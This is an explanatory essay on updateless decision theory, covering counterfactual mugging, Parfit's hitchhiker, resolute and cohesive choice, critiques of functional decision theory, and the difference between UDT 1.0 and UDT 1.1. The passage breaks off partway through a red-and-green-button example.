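# Updateless decision procedures and whether an agent should track its position in time

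## What is an updateless decision procedure, and what does it mean to have a position in time?

An agent that follows an updateless decision procedure compares whole plans of action from a single, fixed state of information, picks the best plan, and carries it out even after learning more. Under standard decision theory, the agent instead revises its probabilities as it learns and takes whatever action looks best by the revised ones. The two methods agree on most choices, such as whether to carry an umbrella, but they differ when an agent's payoff depends on what it would have done in a situation that never happened.

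The dispute over those problems is partly about time. An agent that has settled on a plan once and for all still needs to know when it is Tuesday to keep a Tuesday appointment. It is less obvious what else it could use that knowledge for, or what use it has for knowing that a coin has already landed or that an hour's work on a sum has produced the answer. We need a few terms to say exactly which uses of such information an updateless agent gives up.

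### Expected utility, priors and policies

Decision theorists describe an agent by its probabilities (how likely it thinks states of the world are) and its utilities (how much it values possible outcomes). The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose that passing adds 100 to the student's utility, studying subtracts 10, and studying raises the chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40. Because studying changes the chance of passing, a lazy student would be wrong to argue that it is wasted effort whether one is going to pass or fail.

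An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it assigns before making a given observation or calculation. *Updating* means replacing the prior with probabilities conditional on what the agent has learned, and using those to judge actions. For example, a person updates if they wake up thinking rain has a 30% chance, see black clouds, and then use an 80% chance to decide whether to take an umbrella.

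A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation the agent might make. "Take the umbrella if the clouds are black, otherwise leave it" is a policy, and so is "always leave the umbrella". With two possible observations and two possible actions, there are four deterministic policies, and the agent can calculate the expected utility of each before looking at the sky.

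### Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories

The two best-known decision theories disagree about a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty if it expected the agent to take both. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

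Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had taken only the opaque box, it would expect $990,000, because there would be a 99% chance that the box is full. If it learned that it had taken both boxes, it would expect $11,000, from a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000. So the EDT agent takes only the opaque box.

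Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose causal effects are best in expectation. The predictor has already finished its work, so nothing the agent does now can put money into the box or take it out. Whatever probability the agent gives to the box being full, taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more than taking one. The lazy student's argument has the same form, but it wrongly assumes that the act has no influence on the state, which is true here. So the CDT agent takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000, because the predictor foresaw this choice.

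One-boxers defend their choice in Newcomb's problem by pointing to their winnings. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Neal (2026) observes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus, and argues for taking both boxes against any predictor that someone could build with present technology.

EDT and CDT both have the agent update on its observations. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, state both rules, and in each the agent calculates expected utility conditional on everything it has observed. The rules differ only in how the agent treats its own action, which is evidence under EDT and an intervention from outside under CDT. A view about causes and evidence therefore doesn't settle whether the agent should condition on its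 observations.

In a variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if it expects the agent to take one box *upon seeing the million there*. An agent who sees the million no longer needs evidence about it, so EDT now agrees with CDT that the agent should take both boxes. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a version of CDT that did not condition on the observation would take one box, even though its notion of causation is the same.

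### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example of a conflict between updating and not updating is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor, known to be honest, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000 if the agent would have handed over the $100 on heads. The offer comes only once. The agent first hears of the arrangement after the toss, when the predictor explains it, says that the coin came up heads, and asks for the $100.

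Only two policies matter, and with a predictor that makes no mistakes they compare as follows.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$1,000 | +$450 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, paying is the better policy by $450 in expectation. Once the agent learns that the coin landed heads, the tails payoffs no longer enter the calculation, and the agent chooses between losing $100 and losing nothing.

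An *updateful* agent, one that judges its options by its updated probabilities, therefore refuses, whether it follows CDT or EDT. The CDT agent sees that paying would only cause it to lose the money. The EDT agent already knows that the coin landed heads, so paying would give it no evidence of a better outcome. Yet either agent would have signed a binding contract to pay if offered one early enough, which for the CDT agent means before the predictor studied the agent. An *updateless* agent pays without any contract. It continues to judge the two policies by the prior, in which heads and tails each have probability one half, and by that measure "pay when asked" is still worth $450.

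The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability *r*, whichever policy the agent has, then paying is worth −$50 + $500*r* in advance, and refusing is worth $500(1 − *r*), since the predictor will sometimes reward a refuser by mistake. Paying is better when *r* is above 55%, which a shrewd acquaintance might achieve.

The problem comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In that version, the predictor asks for money on tails and the prize is $10,000, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009) set out the first version of what became updateless decision theory (UDT) and used Nesov's problem as its opening example.

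*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that it calls equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the only predictor the game needs is an opponent who understands the player. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob does best by being honest, and he is good at working out how Alice thinks. If Alice draws a low card and shows it, *p* is zero and she loses nothing. But if she is someone who shows her low cards, Bob will know that her card is high whenever she doesn't show it, and she will lose a full dollar. Showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card leaves Bob at one half and costs her 25 cents every time. The better policy therefore requires Alice to keep a low card hidden, even though showing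 it would avoid any loss. Demski and Garrabrant describe UDT as the recommendation to do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

### Three senses of position

In the mugging, the agent learns how a coin landed, which is a fact about the world. An agent can also learn about its own place in the world, and philosophers call beliefs about this *self-locating*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, who reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library. However much he reads, he doesn't know that he is Lingens or that he is in the library described. He is like someone with a map that has no "you are here" arrow. For an agent that has to act over time, such an arrow could mark at least three things.

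One kind of position in time is clock time. Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, imagines a passenger on a long flight who isn't sure when the plane will land. When she finds out that it is now 6 p.m., she learns where she is in the day and also a fact about the world, that the flight lands after six.

An agent can also be unsure which of several indistinguishable moments it is in, or which of several copies it is. Suppose a man with a fever has to take one tablet each time he wakes in the night. When he wakes in the dark, he cannot tell whether this is the first time or the second. He may still know that he will wake exactly twice, so he is missing no fact about how the night as a whole goes. A bedside clock would help him, but it would not help two copies of a computer program running in the same second. Both could read the time correctly, and neither could determine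 from it which copy it was. Predictors can create this uncertainty too. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and on some views of consciousness a person looking at the boxes could not then tell whether they were the participant or the simulation.

The remaining sense is how much one has already calculated. Before working out 17 × 24, a schoolgirl may be unsure whether the answer is above 400. A minute later she has 408. She has looked at nothing new, and the answer already followed from what she knew. Still, she is in a different position from the one she was in, and the clock doesn't measure the difference, since a faster classmate got there in ten seconds. The name for her earlier state is *logical uncertainty*: uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out.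 Standard probability theory has no room for it. As Demski and Garrabrant note, a probability distribution gives every logical truth probability 1 from the outset, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would never be early or late in a calculation. (People who work on updateless theories speak here of *logical time*, an ordering of facts and decisions by which calculations depend on which others.)

### Policy input and standpoint

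An agent can use any of this information in two different ways, and most of the confusion about whether updateless agents "ignore" what they learn comes from conflating the two.

Information can be a *policy input*, meaning something the policy lets the action depend on. For example, "Leave for the station when the clock reads 8:10" is a policy whose input is a clock reading, and a traveller can choose it the night before. Information can also help fix the agent's *standpoint*, the state of information from which it compares policies. If the traveller's standpoint moves with the clock, then at 8:10 they will compare all the plans again using everything known by then, and may choose a different one.

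An updateless agent uses all its observations to choose what to do, but it doesn't change the standpoint from which it evaluates policies. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes the later version of Wei Dai's procedure in two steps. First, the agent computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and finds the best one, without using any input. Then it receives its actual input, which includes everything it has observed, and produces the output that the best mapping assigns to that input.

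An updateless agent can learn in the ordinary sense. Wei Dai gives the example of an urn holding five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws the balls one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, with a logarithmic score for accuracy. The best policy, judged before the first draw, is to answer with the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball, and 3/8 after two. An updating agent would give the same answers. They agree because the score for each prediction depends only on what the agent predicts after the draws it has actually seen, so an agent can find the best policy by treating each history of draws separately. This method fails in counterfactual mugging, because the payoff on tails depends on the agent's answer on heads.

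The updateless agent in the mugging knows that the coin landed heads. It would bet on heads at any odds, and it hands over the $100 because the predictor has asked, which happens only on heads. It uses the fact that the coin landed heads as an input to its policy, but not to compare the policies again with the probability of tails set to zero. A commenter under Nesov's post made the same point to a reader who thought "updateless" meant behaving the same way in all circumstances. The commenter said it means acting as one's past self would have committed to act in the present situation, and that this can differ a great deal from one situation to the next.

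Two of the three senses of position can serve as inputs to a policy. A clock reading is an observation like any other, and the result of a calculation can also be used, as in the sensible policy "work out the product, and bet if it exceeds 400". But the man with the fever cannot follow the policy "take the tablet on the first waking only", because nothing he can observe separates the first waking from the second. Any policy he can follow gives both wakings the same instruction, or the same odds if he tosses a coin. His position can therefore matter only through the standpoint, as a probability that *this* is the first waking, and it is an open question whether he needs such a probability to act well.

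An updateless agent chooses from a fixed standpoint, so that standpoint must be good enough to choose from. Demski and Garrabrant warn that UDT "only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations", and a realistic agent has to be able to think of possibilities that had never occurred to it. This is not much of a problem for a coin toss, because everyone agrees what the prior should be. Uncertainty about calculations is harder to handle, because comparing policies is itself a calculation, and an agent that had worked out nothing could not compare them. In *Coherent Care*, Demski (2026), a defender of UDT, counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of the theory. He takes one of its main philosophical questions to be what that prior is in real life, including which mathematical truths it should already contain.

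## Why does updating lead agents to abandon their own plans, and is that a mistake?

An agent that updates re-evaluates its options whenever it learns something, using what it now knows. This is usually harmless, because the agent still does what it would have planned to do. A short proof shows the conditions under which this holds, and agents abandon their own plans in cases where those conditions fail.

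### When updating is harmless

Suppose black clouds appear on one morning in three. The chance of rain is 80% on those mornings and 5% on others. Carrying an umbrella lowers an agent's utility by 2, and getting wet lowers it by 10. An agent that waits to see the sky compares a loss of 2 with an expected loss of 8 if the clouds are black, and a loss of 2 with an expected loss of 0.5 if they aren't, so it takes the umbrella only under black clouds. An agent that plans the night before compares four policies. Taking the umbrella only under black clouds has an expected utility of −1, always taking it −2, never taking it −3, and taking it only when the clouds are not black −4. It chooses the first policy, so it acts the same way as the agent that waits.

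They agree because of the law of total expectation, by which an overall average equals the average within each case, weighted by the probability of the case. Write π(o) for the action that a policy π assigns to the observation o, and V(o, a) for the expected utility of doing a once the agent has seen o. Then

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × V(o, π(o)),

where the sum runs over all the observations the agent might make. The action for black clouds appears only in the term for black clouds, so the agent can make the whole sum as large as possible by maximising each term separately. Within a term, P(o) is a fixed positive number and has no bearing on which action is best. The agent just needs the action with the highest V(o, a), and that is the action an updating agent picks when it sees o.

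This argument rests on two assumptions. The payoff after an observation must not depend on what the agent would have done after a different one, and the probability of an observation must not depend on how the agent would respond to it. Earlier actions may still change the chances of later observations, as when a patient decides whether to have a test. An agent that remembers what it has done and seen can handle this by working backwards from its last choice. Counterfactual mugging violates the first assumption, because the payoff after tails depends on what the agent would do after heads.

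Economists have studied the same question through axioms. Ghirardato's *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from conditions on an agent's preferences. One condition, *consequentialism*, requires that once the agent learns that an event has happened, its preference between two plans depends only on what the plans yield given that event. Wei Dai pointed out that anyone who pays in counterfactual mugging violates this axiom, because their preference for paying depends on what it yields on tails.

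Dai also noticed that dividing by the probability of the evidence, as Bayes's rule requires, never changes an agent's choice. The division makes the new probabilities add up to 1, but it rescales the expected utility of every option by the same factor. Updating can change a choice because the agent stops counting the cases that the evidence has ruled out.

The standard economic result on dynamic consistency is correct, but it doesn't guarantee that an expected-utility maximiser will keep to its plan in the mugging. Galanis (2019) explains in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs* that consequentialism and dynamic consistency are both compatible with expected utility and Bayesian updating. Only people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones must give one of them up. But economists usually define dynamic consistency by comparing plans that differ only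 in the branch the agent has reached. The mugging has no such pair of plans, because paying and refusing have different payoffs on tails as well as on heads.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The best-known case in which updating leaves an agent much worse off goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert with no money on him. A driver stops and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She has no way to enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he would pay, and she drives on if she thinks he wouldn't. Dying is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

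| Policy | Driver judges correctly (99%) | Driver judges wrongly (1%) | Expected value in the desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | −$10,990 |
| Refuse on arrival | −$1,000,000 | $0 | −$990,000 |

Paying is better by $979,010, and would still be better if the driver predicted only slightly better than chance. But once the traveller is in the city, he is safe whatever he does, and paying only costs him $1,000. An updating traveller therefore refuses, whether he follows CDT or EDT. The driver can usually foresee this, so such a traveller rarely reaches the city.

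Here the assumption about probabilities fails. In the sum above, the term for arriving in the city is the probability of arriving multiplied by the value of what the traveller does there. Refusing raises the value from −$1,000 to zero but lowers the probability from 99% to 1%. The updating traveller treats that probability as a constant. His policy for the city has its largest effect in the branch where he never leaves the desert, but by the time he chooses, he has stopped counting that branch. An updateless traveller pays because, as *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* explains, an updateless agent maximises *unconditional* expected utility.

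### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Long before anyone proposed UDT, economists were writing about people who abandon their plans. In 1955 Robert Strotz described consumers whose tastes shift, so that they will later want to break the savings plan they like today. Later economists distinguished several ways of responding to this problem, including myopic and sophisticated choice. A *myopic* (or naive) chooser adopts whichever plan looks best now and doesn't foresee abandoning it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what they will want later and picks the best plan among those they would really carry out. In the 1970s Peter Hammond gave the example of a potential addict who would most like to try a drug and then stop. A sophisticated chooser in this position never starts, because they know that after trying the drug they would want to go on.

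Edward McClennen defended a third approach, *resolute* choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best overall and later follows it because it is the plan, even when they would have chosen differently without one.

All three could meet the driver in the desert. The myopic traveller intends to pay, but the driver predicts that he will refuse once he reaches the city, so she leaves him there, to his surprise. The sophisticated traveller is also left behind, but he expects it because he knows he would refuse. He would give up to $979,010 for a device that forced him to pay. The resolute traveller gets a lift and pays the $1,000 when he reaches the city.

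Hammond argued that a choice at any point should depend only on the consequences still attainable from that point, which would make resolve irrational even when it is useful. Mark Machina rejected this in 1989, using the example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply hand it to either. The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, since she still prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance. She is letting a possibility that didn't come about affect what she does now, and few people would call her confused. Her case differs from the mugging because she can say that the toss was fair to both children, whereas the agent who pays on heads can point only to a prize that nobody received.

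The philosopher David Gauthier accepted a limited form of resolve in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He argued that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan passes this test, since he ends up alive and $1,000 poorer instead of dead. Carrying out a failed threat does not, because it leaves the person worse off than if they had never made it. Paying in counterfactual mugging also fails, because when the coin lands heads the payer loses $100 that someone without the policy would have kept. So a person can think that the hitchhiker should pay without accepting the updateless verdict on the mugging.

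### Binding, and a rule that does without it

Another response is to keep standard decision theory and attribute the problem to the agent's situation. The sophisticated traveller accepts his own reasoning and only wishes he had the device. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne gave this response in 2004, and Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, sets out their argument before arguing against it.

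In their main case, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Whatever she does about the others, accepting any given piece makes her a little better off. She therefore accepts every piece and finishes at −9, even though she knew from the start that she would. If she could irrevocably commit herself at the start, she could take the first hundred pieces and stop.

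Eve loses because she evaluates her acts one at a time. Updating doesn't cause the loss, since she learns nothing relevant between one piece and the next. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, discusses another failure that needs no new information. Under some forms of CDT, an agent can rationally choose a plan that it cannot rationally carry out.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that rational agents who cannot bind themselves are exploitable in certain situations, and that this is not a defect in their rationality. Meacham generalizes this into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. "Binding" here means having an extra option, a single act that settles all later choices, rather than having a strong will. A strong-willed traveller who follows standard decision theory would still refuse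 to pay in the city, since paying would violate that theory.

If the principle were right, it would excuse many predictable losses. Meacham recounts an example from Arntzenius in which an EDT agent bets on baseball. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If the agent hears that it will win, it would rather win $2 than $1, and if it hears that it will lose, it would rather lose $1 than $2. So an EDT agent bets on the Red Sox every time and can expect to lose $7 in total, while someone who ignored the predictor and bet on the Yankees could expect to gain $7. The EDT agent doesn't take into account that its choice of team affects how often it hears good news. Before the series began,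 it would have committed to betting on the Yankees if it could.

Binding does not always help a CDT agent. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before the agent was born, the agent can never cause the box to be full by binding itself, so it still takes both boxes.

Meacham rejects the principle. To say that the agents would be all right if they could bind themselves is to say that they would be all right in some other situation, and that is no defence of what the theory has them do in this one. He grants that nobody should blame a theory for losses that *no* rule could avoid, but these losses don't qualify, and to prove it he writes down a rule that avoids them. Let a comprehensive strategy *s* assign an available act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its cohesive expected utility is

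CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) × iu(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, iu(*w*) is the utility the agent initially gives to *w*, and ic(*w* : *s*) is the agent's initial credence in *w* on the supposition that it follows *s*. That supposition can be causal or evidential, which gives two versions of the theory. *Cohesive decision theory* requires the agent to perform whatever act the best strategy picks out for its present problem. In effect, the agent does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing to have bound itself, to remember a plan or to have unusual willpower.

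This is very close to UDT, though Meacham reached it from within academic philosophy and doesn't use UDT's picture of the agent as an algorithm. The standpoint from which the agent evaluates policies stays fixed, but the policy still takes what the agent has learned as an input, because a decision problem includes the agent's current credences.

When people asked why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by their *initial* credences, Meacham replied that they were assuming what they meant to show if "reasonable" just meant what standard decision theory prescribes. He was less sure which credences should count as initial. A person's first credences seem an arbitrary choice, so he preferred something like "ur-priors", the credences a person ought to have if they had no evidence.

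He also admitted that the theory has awkward consequences of its own. For example, an alcoholic might enjoy the company at the local bar but expect to start drinking if he goes. His best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. The theory ranks strategies by how well things go if the agent follows them, and ignores the chance that the agent won't.

### Does a past self have any authority?

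Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend *time-slice rationality*, the view that what a person should rationally do or believe at a time depends on their state at that time, and that their earlier selves have no more authority over them than other people do. DiGiovanni uses this view against updateless theories in *Against dynamic consistency*. He argues that your Monday and Tuesday selves share values but have different evidence, and that there is no privileged body of evidence that both should act on. If their choices together produce a loss that another pair of choices would have avoided, then two decision-makers have failed to coordinate, and neither was in a position to choose both actions.

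DiGiovanni answers the obvious objection, that people do make decisions for their later selves, by distinguishing intentions from commitments. If Monday's self can bind Tuesday's, it should, and standard decision theory already recommends this. But merely intending that Tuesday's self will take one transparent box does not bind that self, just as endorsing a social norm does not oblige other people to follow it. Ordinary resolutions work because the later self has its own reasons to cooperate. Someone who planned to go to the gym still wants to be fit when the time comes, and someone who promised to keep a secret has a conscience. A person who can see money in both boxes has no comparable reason to take only one.

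The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the opposing intuition well. In the desert, the traveller would gladly rig up a bomb to blow off his own arm in the city if he didn't pay, so Carlsmith asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni replies with a parallel case. The traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets the driver in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. DiGiovanni argues that she has no reason to do it, even though she shares her son's values.

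I don't think the parallel holds.

However, the parallel leaves out that the driver stopped because of what she expected the *son* to do. If she had stopped because of what she expected the mother to do, the updateless answer would be that the mother should burn the money, which would seem about as odd as the advice to the son. DiGiovanni's underlying objection is that the driver has already made her judgement by the time anyone reaches the city, and this applies equally to mother and son.

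A different reply is that time-slice rationality has implausible consequences. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz defends norms that tie a person's present beliefs directly to their past ones. He argues that if rationality only required beliefs to fit present sensory input, people would have to give up most of their beliefs about their surroundings whenever they closed their eyes. A time-slice theorist can answer that present evidence includes memories, but Schwarz finds that philosophers who say this rarely explain what they count as evidence. His argument gives the updateless side little support, though. The traditional norm linking past and present beliefs is conditionalisation, the rule for updating, and Schwarz's own proposal adjusts it for beliefs about one's own location, so someone could accept that past beliefs constrain present ones and still refuse to pay the driver.

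DiGiovanni concedes that it may be reasonable, in advance, to convince oneself that updatelessness is rational. The remaining dispute is over agents who never had the chance to do so. Nobody could make plans before learning whether they would exist, or before knowing any mathematics, so in some cases where people invoke updatelessness, no earlier self could have wanted the commitment. Meacham's ur-priors have the same problem, since no actual person ever held them. An updateless theorist who judges policies by such a prior has to explain its authority without appealing to anyone's past plans.

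### Paying for worlds one knows are not actual

The philosopher William MacAskill used a case called Bomb to raise a related objection to functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT developed by Yudkowsky and Soares. An agent must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box costs $100 and the left-hand one is free. A predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected the agent to choose the right-hand one on seeing a bomb, and otherwise left the left-hand box empty. The agent sees a bomb. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict its behaviour again.

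An agent that sees a bomb in the left-hand box could save its life by paying $100 to take the other box. Functional decision theory (FDT) has it take the left-hand box and die. Judged by the prior, that is the better policy unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶, because an agent with that policy almost never sees a bomb. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, holds that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of every payoff should take the option that pays most, and shouldn't give anything up for the sake of worlds it knows are not actual.

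Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*, which began as a referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. People who never pay blackmailers may well receive fewer threats, which is a reason to commit early to never paying. But Schwarz doesn't see how this bears on the choice of someone who has already been threatened, since they can no longer avoid the threat.

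Defenders of updateless theories reply that the critics have assumed their own measure of success. When MacAskill says that the agent in Bomb throws away utility, he means utility as judged after seeing the bomb. Judged by the prior, the agent that pays $100 does worse. MacAskill thought it absurd to judge by the prior. He gave the example of someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since tasted both avocado and hummus and now knows that they prefer hummus. He argued that they shouldn't order avocado just because it was the better choice by their prior. Demski answers that always ordering avocado isn't the best policy by the prior, because the policy "order whichever I turn out to like" beats it. Planning and updating agree in the sandwich example because both assumptions of the proof hold, but they disagree in Bomb, where the assumptions don't both hold.

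Demski's reply settles the sandwich case but not Bomb, where each side still judges by its own standpoint. Bomb may be persuasive partly because its predictor is hard to believe in. A real person who saw the bomb would suspect that the story about the predictor was false. An updateless agent can allow for this too, if its prior includes that possibility. Suppose that dying is as bad as losing $10 million, and that the prior gives more than one chance in 100,000 to a bomb being there whatever the agent would do. Then paying the $100 is the better policy even when judged in advance. MacAskill can stipulate such doubts away, and the updateless agent then has to accept that it should not pay, even after seeing the bomb. But intuitions about ordinary bombs are a poor guide to a case where the predictor errs once in 10²⁴ times.

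### Do the other branches matter?

One way to give the prior some authority is to argue that the other branches are real in some sense. Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists several interpretations of probabilities over possible worlds. They might measure how real each world is. Or all possible worlds might be real, and an agent's probabilities might measure how much it cares about each. This second interpretation is less strange than it sounds, because an expected-utility calculation uses probabilities only to multiply utilities, and measures of caring could be used the same way.

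If probabilities measure how much an agent cares about each branch, updating looks like a mistake about values. When the coin in counterfactual mugging lands heads, the agent learns which branch it is in, but not that the tails branch has ceased to exist, so it has no reason to stop caring about what happens there. Paying $100 in the heads branch is then a good bargain, because it means someone in the tails branch receives a much larger sum.

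Dai built this attitude into the first version of UDT. The agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory* has preferences about how a list of programs should run, each of which might be the universe it lives in. It never sets a program's probability to zero after an observation. It may *ignore* the programs that its present choice cannot affect, which is why it behaves like an updating agent in the umbrella case. Dai even suggested physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically as the default setting for a general decision theory.

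The argument works only for an agent that cares about all branches impartially, and many people seem to care more about what happens in the one they are in. A utility function defined over complete histories of all the programs cannot express that preference, because it does not mark which branch the agent is in. A person with this preference can refuse the mugger without making an error of reasoning. Mathematical cases are harder still. We can imagine a branch where the coin landed tails, but there is no possible world in which 17 × 24 is something other than 408, and it is unclear what it would mean to care about one.

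In 2026, whether updatelessness *needs* such a metaphysics became the subject of a long argument on LessWrong, the online forum where Dai had first published UDT. The argument that it does starts with an AI that someone switches on and immediately blackmails, before it can commit itself to anything. Defenders of FDT and UDT often point out that agents who refuse to pay do better on average. Almost everyone accepts that this is a reason to become such an agent beforehand, but this AI never had that chance, and refusing makes the only situation it has ever been in worse. Its refusal makes sense if other branches exist and matter, or if the AI might itself be a computation inside the blackmailer's prediction. These are claims about what exists, and on this view defenders of FDT should state them openly instead of arguing about what "rational" means.

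Several people replied that decision theorists consider unreal situations all the time. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent works out the results of acts it won't perform, and nobody accuses it of believing in worlds where it performs them. Likewise, a gambler can average over the faces of a die without supposing that the universe splits. The other side answered that the difference in degree is large, because the CDT agent considers only situations that fit what it sees, while the updateless agent gives weight to situations that its own observations exclude.

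Another reply used poker as an analogy. Good players randomise, and they will fold when the dice roll selects folding, even in a single game against a stranger, without thinking about alternate realities. The analogy fails because, in equilibrium, a player who randomises between folding and raising has the same expected winnings either way, so following the dice costs nothing. Alice's card game is a better example because when she draws a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents more than showing it would.

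The replies show that an agent can *follow* an updateless procedure without believing in other branches, because the calculation needs only a prior and a list of policies. They don't give the newly created AI a reason to care about the result. It could have one without any metaphysics if it valued how things would have gone in situations it knows never happened. The LessWrong critic doubted that anyone could care about something they didn't at some level believe to be real. Machina's mother seems to be a counterexample, because she gives weight to the chance Benjamin had without needing to believe that he is eating the treat somewhere.

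## Can a policy chosen in advance take account of what time it is?

An updateless agent can take account of the time, since its policy may depend on a clock reading. Whether knowing the time helps the agent depends on which version of UDT it follows. Under the older version, an agent can lose money because someone told it the time.

### The two versions of UDT

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write both versions in the same notation. Under UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's first version, an agent that observes *o* takes the action

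π∗(o) = argmaxₐ Eₚ(u | π∗(o) = a).

Here argmaxₐ is the available action *a* that makes the expression after it largest, *u* is the agent's utility, and Eₚ is the expected value under the prior *p*. The agent's own policy, whatever it turns out to be, is π∗, so the condition "π∗(o) = a" means "on seeing *o*, I do *a*". For each action, the agent supposes this about itself and averages its utility over everything the prior allows, including the cases in which it never sees *o*. It then takes the action with the highest average. An EDT agent would also condition on having seen *o*, which removes those cases from the average.

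The definition refers to itself, since π∗ appears on both sides. This isn't circular, because the agent doesn't yet know its own policy and so can suppose that the policy contains a certain action without supposing something it already knows to be true or false. Demski and colleagues handle the self-reference with a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code.

Dai replaced this rule in 2010 with UDT 1.1:

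π∗ = argmax_π Eₚ(u | π∗ = π),

where π ranges over every policy the agent could have. This is the two-step procedure that McAllister describes. Under UDT 1.0, the agent's actual input enters the expected-utility calculation itself, so the agent has to calculate again for each new observation. Under UDT 1.1, an agent that remembers the best policy never has to.

Suppose a courier falls asleep in her van and, by her prior, is equally likely to wake at noon or at one o'clock. The customer waits at the front door at noon and at the back door at one, and pays $10 if the parcel comes to the right door. The policy "front at noon, back at one" has an expected value of $10, going to the same door at either time has an expected value of $5, and "back at noon, front at one" earns nothing. She wakes, sees that it is one o'clock, and goes to the back door. The prior she used to evaluate the policies still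 gives noon a probability of one half. UDT 1.0 also selects the back door, because going there when the clock reads one adds $5 to her expected earnings, whatever she would have done at noon.

A policy can take an agent's memories as input, just as it can take clock readings. Demski and colleagues count an agent's memory as part of its observation, and in *Towards a New Decision Theory* the agent's input is a single string that holds "all of your memories and sensory data". A policy can therefore depend on how many times the agent has already done something, if the agent remembers, but not on the time itself. If a stopped clock gives the same reading all day and the agent remembers nothing that separates one hour from another, the policy has only one entry for all those hours.

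UDT 1.1 requires a lot of computation. An agent with one yes-or-no choice for each minute of a day must plan for 1,440 clock readings, which gives about 10⁴³³ policies. Under UDT 1.0, the agent compares two actions when each minute comes. Demski and colleagues don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that settles all its choices in one computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a situation. They are therefore still interested in UDT 1.0, despite a flaw Dai found in it.

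### Red and green buttons

To illustrate the flaw, Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing if it presses one of each. The experimenter explains the payments beforehand, and the agent remembers this explanation throughout.

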